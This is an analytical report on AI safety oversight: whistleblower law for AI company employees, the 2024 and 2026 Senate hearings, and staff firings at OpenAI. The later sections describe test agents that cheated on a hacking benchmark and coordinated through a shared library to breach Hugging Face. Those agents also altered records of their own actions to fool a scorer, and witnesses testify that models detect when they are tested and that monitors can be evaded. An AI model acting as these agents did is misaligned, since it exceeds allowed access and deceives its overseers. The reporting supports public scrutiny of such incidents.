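Engineers can stop a rocket launch even after its date is set. The useful test of an AI company is therefore whether anyone responsible for safety can delay a release. On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was leaving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The new committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, while its predecessor could only make recommendations.

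A year later OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety decisions would come before financial considerations. Fortune (2025) described this promise as central to the commitments OpenAI made to restructure as a public benefit corporation. It gave officials outside the company a commitment they could hold OpenAI to, which Saunders and Toner had both said was missing. OpenAI has also delayed a release over safety. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open model, saying it needed more safety tests, but that was a chief executive's decision and does not show what the committee would do if he disagreed.

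Three of the witnesses thought companies gave individual employees the wrong incentives too. Early in his time at Facebook, Harris met someone who said he would never join a team like Civic Integrity, because the best it could achieve was that something did not happen, which left nothing to write in a performance review. Harris had also heard of managers asking staff to prove that their work had led to fewer public relations emergencies.

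Mitchell said in her written testimony that nobody at a technology company gets promoted "for the bad headlines that never exist". An engineer who adds a feature can count its users, but a safety researcher who prevents a scandal can't easily show that it would otherwise have happened. She told the senators that safety specialists rise more slowly as a result, so fewer of them become leaders who could change what the company rewards.

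Because Google rewarded launches, she had turned part of her safety work into something the company could launch. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards became common across the industry. This suggests that a company can reward safety work if it chooses something to count. It could also count the faults that staff find before a release.

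Competition makes it harder for a company to change on its own. Harris recalled that Facebook decided in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos, and that TikTok then won many of those users by showing them more. He also repeated a joke he said people told at two or more of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies and the bear eats the slowest one. A company that thinks this way only needs to be a little more careful than its worst competitor, and if all the companies cut their safety teams together, none of them faces a greater risk from regulators.

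All this testimony is about ordinary corporate life, much of which would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large firm. That makes it believable, but it also means a senator could accept all of it and still think AI was no more dangerous than social media.

### "How much is enough?"

Hawley wanted to know whether Altman had told the Senate the truth. He reminded Toner that she had accused Altman earlier that year of giving OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She said she had been thinking partly of the Deployment Safety Board and Microsoft's breach. She then praised OpenAI's newer Preparedness Framework, but noted that the company had since reassigned the respected expert who ran the team behind it.

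Hawley read out Altman's statement that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI carried out "extensive testing", brought in outsiders to review and audit the model, improved its behaviour and set up "robust safety and monitoring systems". He asked the witness whether that was accurate in her experience.

Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way". She said the question was how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives drive the decision.

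Toner's answer was more damaging than it may have sounded, because by accepting Altman's statement she drew attention to how little it committed OpenAI to do. "Extensive" and "robust" set no minimum, so a company that tests a model for a week can use those words as easily as one that tests it for six months, and a law that repeated them would not require either company to do more. To show that Altman had lied, Toner would have had to prove that his statement was false and that he knew it. OpenAI could have responded with a list of tests and outside experts, and the senators would have been left arguing about Altman's honesty.

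Altman's statement that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months could be true and still badly mislead a senator who did not know that, before the public launch, tens of thousands of people in India were using the model without the safety board's approval.

Toner also explained how a sincere promise can come to mean very little. A company has to put the commitment into words, and its staff then make many small decisions about who receives which information, and when. The safety team might help plan a product from the start, or it might receive the product two weeks before the deadline with instructions to make it as good as possible. Either way, the company can say its safety team reviewed the product. Toner said she was describing a pattern across the industry and had no particular incident at OpenAI in mind.

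One weakness in Toner's answer is that anyone can ask "how much is enough?" about any company, however careful. She offered no figure, and she had told the senators in writing that nobody had reliable methods for assessing the risks. She gave them a strong reason not to accept the companies' assurances as a substitute for rules, but she did not show, or claim to show, that OpenAI's testing had been inadequate.

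### What o1 could do for a biologist

Only one of the reports was about what a model could do. Saunders testified that o1 was "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

The second half of that sentence closely follows OpenAI's o1 system card, the safety report the company had published five days earlier. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the second of four levels, because it could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. Saunders left out two of the company's qualifications. OpenAI wrote that the risk was limited because such experts already knew a great deal, and that the model did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, which takes laboratory skills that a chatbot cannot supply.

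Calling o1 the "first" was accurate only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "low" in the same category, so o1 was a step up on the company's own scale. But that scale was less than a year old, and OpenAI had applied it to few models. Amodei had also said that 2023 tools gave partial help of this kind.

Saunders cited o1 in arguing that a developer might miss a dangerous ability if it did not test rigorously. The example partly weakens his argument, because OpenAI had tested for this ability, found it and published the result. He acknowledged that the company had pioneered some of this testing, but he was concerned that it had repeatedly put speed before rigour and might miss a more dangerous ability in a later model.

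Later models did reach higher levels. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "high" for biological and chemical risk, the level above o1's. It gave GPT-5 the same rating that August, and in February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for both biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity.

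The companies described the first of these classifications as precautions. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. Saunders was right about the direction of change, as he had been about o1's programming, and the companies' classifications are stronger evidence for his claim than his description of o1 was. However, the companies chose the tests and set the thresholds themselves, which is why he had asked the senators to require outside testing before and after a model's release.

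## Legal protection for employees who report AI risks

An AI company's own staff are the people most likely to notice that it has skipped a safety test, unless a law requires outside testing. In September 2024, an employee who reported a skipped test could lose their job, and most American whistleblower law did not protect them, because skipping the test was legal.

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked the Senate to close this gap in whistleblower law. In the exchange transcribed in Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), Toner said that technology companies faced so few rules that many worrying practices weren't illegal, which left it unclear whether whistleblower protections applied. Saunders wanted to protect anyone who suspected a risk to society, even if they didn't suspect a crime. Blumenthal agreed that failing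 to build safety features into a product might be unethical and harmful, yet a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover it.

The witnesses also said that employees did not know whom to call. Saunders said it was very unclear which parts of government had the expertise to understand a concern and some ability to act on it. Mitchell, who had taught herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a non-disclosure agreement, wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. She said it was "you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers would exploit the smallest mistake.

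### A cancelled test under the law of 2024

Suppose a California company has publicly promised to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Two days before a launch, a manager cancels the test to keep to the schedule. A member of the testing team objects, but the manager does not change the decision, and the employee considers reporting the cancellation to the authorities.

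Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, raised the rushed testing of GPT-4o in his August 2024 letter to OpenAI. Warren and Trahan raised the use of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it.

California's general whistleblower law was fairly strong in 2024. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protected employees who told a government agency or their boss about what they reasonably believed was a breach of the law. But no law required AI companies to test their models for pathogen risks, so an employee who reported a cancelled test would have had to find some other breach. If the company had told investors that it tested every model, cancelling the test might have made that statement fraudulent. If it had told customers, the employee might have called the statement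 deceptive advertising. Either way, the employee would have risked their career on a legal theory and had to explain pathogens to an agency that specialises in finance or consumer protection.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act applies only to government employees. The Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", even one that breaks no law. They add that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. An AI company employee who reported a danger that broke no law would therefore have had more protection in New York than in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

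### Four attempts to close the gap

The table compares the whistleblower clause in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, with three later measures.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill of May 2025) | EU rules (for AI Act breaches since August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and leavers |
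| What they can report | Breaches of the bill's safety rules, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if legal | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, security failures, or a substantial and specific danger that the company fails to address | Breaches of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To whom | Attorney general, labor commissioner, or the company through an anonymous channel | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited cases |
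| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information true |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Can a contract waive the right? | No | No | No, and the company cannot force arbitration | No |

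SB 1047 would have helped the tester most directly. It would have let employees go to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was complying with every state and federal law. Saunders asked the US Senate for almost exactly this three weeks after California's legislature passed the bill. Newsom vetoed it, but his veto message did not criticise this clause.

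The working group that Newsom then appointed identified the same gap in its final report in June 2025. It observed that a company could take a serious risk and break its own public promises without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports.

SB 53 closes part of the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company commits in its framework to testing a model for biological weapons risks and then cancels the test, it has probably broken the law. The tester can report that to the attorney general without having to show that the model is dangerous.

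SB 53 protects employees who report a danger above a catastrophic threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report a breach of the act itself, and the threshold does not apply to those reports. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this second protection when they write that the act protects safety disclosures only above the threshold.

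The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company that promises only "appropriate evaluations" can cancel a particular one without clearly breaking that promise. The tester would then have to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, without the test most likely to have provided the evidence. An employee is therefore in a better legal position if the company tests carefully and ignores a bad result than if it never runs the test.

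SB 53 also protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw a manager cancel a promised test would not qualify, nor would a contractor hired to run it. "Illusion" is too harsh, though, because cancelling a promised test may now break state law, and the engineer could probably fall back on section 1102.5, which covers any employee who reports a violation. The contractor is worse off because that section also protects only employees.

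### The federal bill and the meaning of "specific"

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would give private-sector AI workers roughly the same danger standard that government employees already have. Sayidali and colleagues want a stronger version, but they call the bill the most robust federal protection for AI employees drafted so far. They say courts have not required an impending catastrophe before an employee can speak up.

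But courts do expect the reported danger to be concrete. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a US Park Police chief who had told a newspaper that short staffing endangered the public. A federal appeals court weighed how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. If judges read the AI bill the same way, a tester who reported seeing a model give working advice on pathogens would have a good claim, but an employee who reported only that colleagues expected AGI in three years would have a poor one.

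The bill seems likely to protect reports of practice more readily than forecasts, and Saunders's testimony included both. His estimate of a 10 per cent chance that somebody would build a catastrophically dangerous system is probably too vague to count as a specific danger. His claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is much closer to what the bill protects, because the bill separately covers security failures that could let someone steal AI technology.

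The bill had not reached a vote by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also say it extends coverage to contractors, although a petition on the Whistleblower Network News site describes the original bill as already covering them.

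Another federal proposal could remove protection. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft senators were negotiating in September would also override state AI laws. If the version Congress passed displaced SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower clause, the tester would have roughly the same legal protection as in 2024. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections.

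### The European rules

The European Union's existing whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than either California measure. Someone who has left the company, or who learned of a problem while applying for a job there, can qualify. If an employer penalizes someone who reported a breach, it has to prove that it acted for some other reason.

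The directive still mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, but the AI Act makes much more illegal than American law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find, so cancelling the biological weapons test could be a breach regardless of what the company had promised. The directive also covers conduct that technically obeys a rule but defeats its purpose, such as running a test designed to find nothing.

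EU member states enforce whistleblower protection through their own national law, so an employee in San Francisco would struggle to benefit from it. A colleague in the same company's Dublin or Paris office, with the same information about a cancelled test, would have a much better claim.

### Did the 2024 witnesses inspire these measures?

The dates make it hard to defend a strong claim that the Senate hearing influenced whistleblower protections. California's legislature passed SB 1047's whistleblower clause before the hearing, and Wiener carried the idea over into SB 53. At the federal level, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, more than six weeks before the hearing. He relied on OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission and their letter to its chairman. He also wrote that he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over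 a decade, so his interest in the problem began long before his interest in AI.

The hearing may have helped Grassley find allies. Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn questioned the witnesses in September 2024 and co-sponsored his bill eight months later. Brian Schatz, another co-sponsor, had led the senators' letter to OpenAI in July 2024. The testimony may have persuaded some senators, or those who already cared about the subject may have been the ones who attended. When Sayidali and colleagues made the case for the bill in 2026, they opened with Kokotajlo's equity and the Right to Warn letter rather than with anything the witnesses told the Senate.

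### OpenAI dismisses three safety staff

SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October 2026, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers both sides at length. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation into a swarm of its AI agents that escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluators OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

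OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the decision was related to speaking out and said it did not dismiss anybody for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

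According to a later Free Press Journal report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI thought the three researchers might have leaked model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, names the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically.

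In a letter on 8 October, the researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and denied leaking concerns about its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and they wrote that the way it had fired them was discouraging colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI responded that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

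Korbak and Balesni recall different explanations from OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

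Wang says OpenAI told her she had opened an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside groups. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and nobody removed it when she told the IT department she no longer needed it and asked them to do so. According to Koch, Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. If so, dismissal looks harsh, but OpenAI maintains that there was more to the case than the researchers have disclosed.

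In the case of Korbak and Balesni, the two sides may be describing the same conversations. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still tell the auditor too much, but a company can also resent an employee for being frank with an auditor it invited in. Whether the researchers did anything wrong depends on what they passed on and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The disappearing messages make that harder to establish, because any that are gone can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers. Many people use the setting out of habit, but a company looking for a leak would reasonably find it suspicious.

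OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired Korbak, METR's main contact at the company. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, considers the timing hypocritical. It looks bad, but the firing would be hypocritical only if Korbak's contact with METR was authorised and was the reason he was fired. OpenAI denies that it was the reason. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives a dismissed employee no legal claim.

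### Twenty House Democrats write to Altman

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

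Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote in the letter that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This closely resembles the case of the cancelled test, except that here damage followed.

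On 31 August, OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar without mentioning the warnings. In September, Casar called the company's unwillingness to answer Congress "deeply concerning". Individual members of Congress cannot compel OpenAI to hand over the records that could settle the dispute. A committee would have to issue a subpoena.

### Which protections could apply

SB 53 is the law most likely to apply if the three worked in California. Korbak and Balesni investigated a serious safety incident, so they probably count as covered employees. Whether Wang does depends on her exact duties. Protection for all three would also depend on whom they told. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so the law does not protect reports to them, however serious the danger.

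The federal bill would have added Congress to the list of recipients, but no private evaluators. The European directive also treats public authorities as the main channel outside the company. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories asked for a way to reach a suitable independent organisation. None of the four measures provides one, although independent evaluators have since become one of the main ways to check what AI companies do.

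The researchers might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. If any of them had warned a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, they would need to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. It would have to produce the investigation, which it has so far only described. OpenAI might still win if the researchers did break its information rules.

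That shift in the burden of proof matters because an employer's motive is hard for outsiders to see. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. An employer with an honest reason for dismissing a critic will also find it hard to convince the critic's colleagues.

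### Trade secrets and spies

Companies raise a serious objection that broad protection could shelter people who leak valuable secrets. OpenAI had reason to worry about this in October 2026. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A spy caught copying model designs would have good reason to claim to be a whistleblower. Joshua Achiam had raised a similar worry about leaks in response to the Right to Warn letter.

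Much of the drafting already limits the exposure of trade secrets. All three American measures protect outside reports made to public officials, not to journalists or rival companies. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a competitor cannot use that law to get a copy. Under the European directive, a person who reveals a trade secret must have reasonable grounds to think that doing so was necessary to expose the breach. Under that test, the tester could hand over the cancelled test plan but would have trouble justifying handing over a copy of the model.

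The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law could therefore be protected from dismissal under a new whistleblower law and still face a trade secrets claim over the documents they disclosed. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every report that the new law protects.

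Disclosures to outside evaluators are harder to protect. Anyone can found a safety group, so protecting anything an employee tells one would be reckless. A legislature could instead approve particular evaluators, bind them to secrecy and require each company to set out in writing what its staff may tell them. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance what Korbak could tell METR.

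## The Senate and New York City Council hearings of autumn 2026

In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in support of SB 1047 and conceded that OpenAI's lapses had caused no catastrophe, because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Two years later, when Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee and then to New York City Council, he could point to an accident OpenAI had admitted, in which hundreds of its AI agents broke into another company.

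### How the agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards in the customer versions to find out the most the models could do.

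Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of agents that had been given tasks, many of them impossible. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software library. About 1,200 agents used the library as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company.

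The agents were looking for clues about how the test was scored. They had already found a shortcut to the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version did not check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that they were breaking the rules, but carried on. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers until a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

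Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

Bill Dally had told senators in 2023 that a model could not take over an aircraft, because nobody had connected it to the controls. OpenAI had deliberately left these agents unconnected to the internet, but they found their own way onto it. However, OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed their usual restraints. It later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how a public chatbot behaves, but better evidence of whether agents stay within a developer's limits, because OpenAI had told them to use only the specified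 weakness.

A Fortune reporter (2026) printed a 23-page report on the attack to read on the subway and called it "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the software library. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders who handled the crash did not realise that agents had been exchanging messages.

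OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them, largely with the help of AI, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It told the public on 21 July, before it had finished investigating, and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

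OpenAI conceded more in August, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred" and calling it a "warning shot". The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for.

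### From the breach to a Senate investigation

A week after OpenAI's first admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development. In a passage read out on Democracy Now!, it said that society "may need the option to buy time". The request was cautious, since it sought only the ability to slow development later. Signing also took less courage than it had taken employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to sign in support of SB 1047, because some company leaders signed too. Still, it drew far more signatories than the Right to Warn letter, which had only 13 two years earlier.

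On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). He also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030.

That is a report of belief, much like Helen Toner's in 2024, and the word "could" does not indicate how likely they think it is. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, agreed with Coxon. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That period runs to about 2036, several years beyond Coxon's.

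Senator Josh Hawley, who now chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, soon used these warnings. He opened an investigation into the breach on 10 September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) quotes his letter to Sam Altman, in which he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week given a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing everyone within a decade. Hawley kept the estimate and its time frame intact and attributed it to the researchers. Richard Blumenthal had been less careful with Toner's testimony in 2024, when he presented some staff members' expectations to the committee as a prediction.

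Hawley told Altman that he would investigate both the hacking and the "growing allegations" of existential risk. OpenAI's records could show who knew about the message board in May and why the tests continued, but no document could confirm or refute Hubinger's 10 per cent figure.

He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report and given the outside investigators a limited view. He sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account of its findings. Both points are fair, because OpenAI decided what to leave out but still published far more about this breach than Microsoft had about its test of GPT-4 in India.

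Other members of Congress acted the same week. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News noted that Congress had a long record of failing to pass even narrow technology bills.

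### Five witnesses and an empty chair

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists as witnesses Chris Painter, president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos also testified. Kokotajlo, who by then led the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, was the only former employee of a frontier AI company whose account of that company was at issue.

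Hawley said he had invited Altman and Altman had declined. OpenAI did not deny this. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that OpenAI had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings are a poor substitute for sworn public testimony, which Altman gave in May 2023, when OpenAI had much less to explain.

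Painter gave the most detailed evidence about the breach. He had not investigated it himself, but two of his staff had. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he testified that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious plan to cheat on the test, and that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. (He put the number launched at about 10,000, while his colleagues had written "tens of thousands".)

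The word "conceal" needs qualifying. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always in small experiments. In every case they examined, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This does not show that the agents were plotting against OpenAI's staff, but it is still worrying because a method for fooling a scorer might later fool a security team.

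Gaudette described a more ordinary danger, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker had used AI to find a way towards the utility's control systems and to try thousands of passwords rapidly. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was making existing kinds of attack faster and easier rather than creating new kinds.

### Kokotajlo's case about automated research

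Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024, so he had no firsthand knowledge of the breach. He used it to support an argument about what would happen next.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's spoken statement in full. He started from the claim that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies are now trying to automate the rest of AI research, and he put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. If they did, he expected AI swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People who now manage AI workers would then be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would have to rely on AI to explain what the company was doing. An AI that had picked up goals its developers did not want would be building its own successors.

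Kokotajlo's forecast is about a different event from his 2024 estimate, which gave even odds of AGI by 2027. But AGI in the usual sense should be able to do AI research, so anyone who gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2027 should have given automated research at least roughly the same chance by then. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have shifted his timeline later by a year or so. He may have had good reasons for the change, and a senator comparing the two statements might have asked what they were.

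Hobbhahn gave a similar date, telling the senators that the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, but he gave no probability. Nobody at the hearing could test either estimate. Kokotajlo also did not specify how much human help a company's research could involve and still count as automated.

Kokotajlo's best evidence about life inside the companies was a statement on AI risk that Dan Selsam, a researcher who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, had recently published. Kokotajlo read part of it aloud. Selsam wrote that he "barely" looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations of their work. This is a first-hand account of his own habits, and he had no obvious reason to make himself look careless. He also predicted that models would "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", meaning that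 they would appear to have the goals their developers intended without having them. That prediction needs much more support than his account of how he works.

### Whether people will still notice

Kokotajlo told the senators that companies would soon be much worse at spotting misbehaviour in their models. He thought models increasingly detected when they were being tested, so their behaviour in tests would soon reveal almost nothing about how they would act elsewhere.

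The Hugging Face agents give this partial support. They studied the test closely and came to a wrong conclusion about how its scorer worked. Kokotajlo also said they had apparently received some alignment training and earned reasonable scores on alignment tests beforehand, which suggests that those tests missed something important. But the agents knew they were in a test when they broke the rules, and they did not disguise their reasoning. The test revealed a great deal about bad behaviour, although OpenAI had set out to measure something else.

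Hobbhahn also warned that developers were losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators relied on this text to reconstruct the attack. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from communicating in ways people could not interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand.

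Hobbhahn's memorable answer described only one model's partly unreadable notes. OpenAI found that software that reads the agents' reasoning was very effective at flagging the July attack once it was run on the records. In July, OpenAI had failed to look at reasoning it could still read. That failure is easier to fix than the one Kokotajlo fears, but it gives little reason to trust the company with the harder problem.

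Finally, he expected models to become so good at hacking that they might erase the evidence of their actions. The altered transcripts show agents trying this. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious cases and said they might have missed subtler ones.

Kokotajlo compared AI safety to psychology rather than engineering to explain why these problems would be hard to fix. Developers train a model and then study how it behaves, instead of designing each part to do a known job. He thought companies working this way and in a hurry could easily mistake "duct tape" for a solution. For example, OpenAI's repair of its software library in early July removed the message board, but no one in charge understood what the board was, and agents had built another within days.

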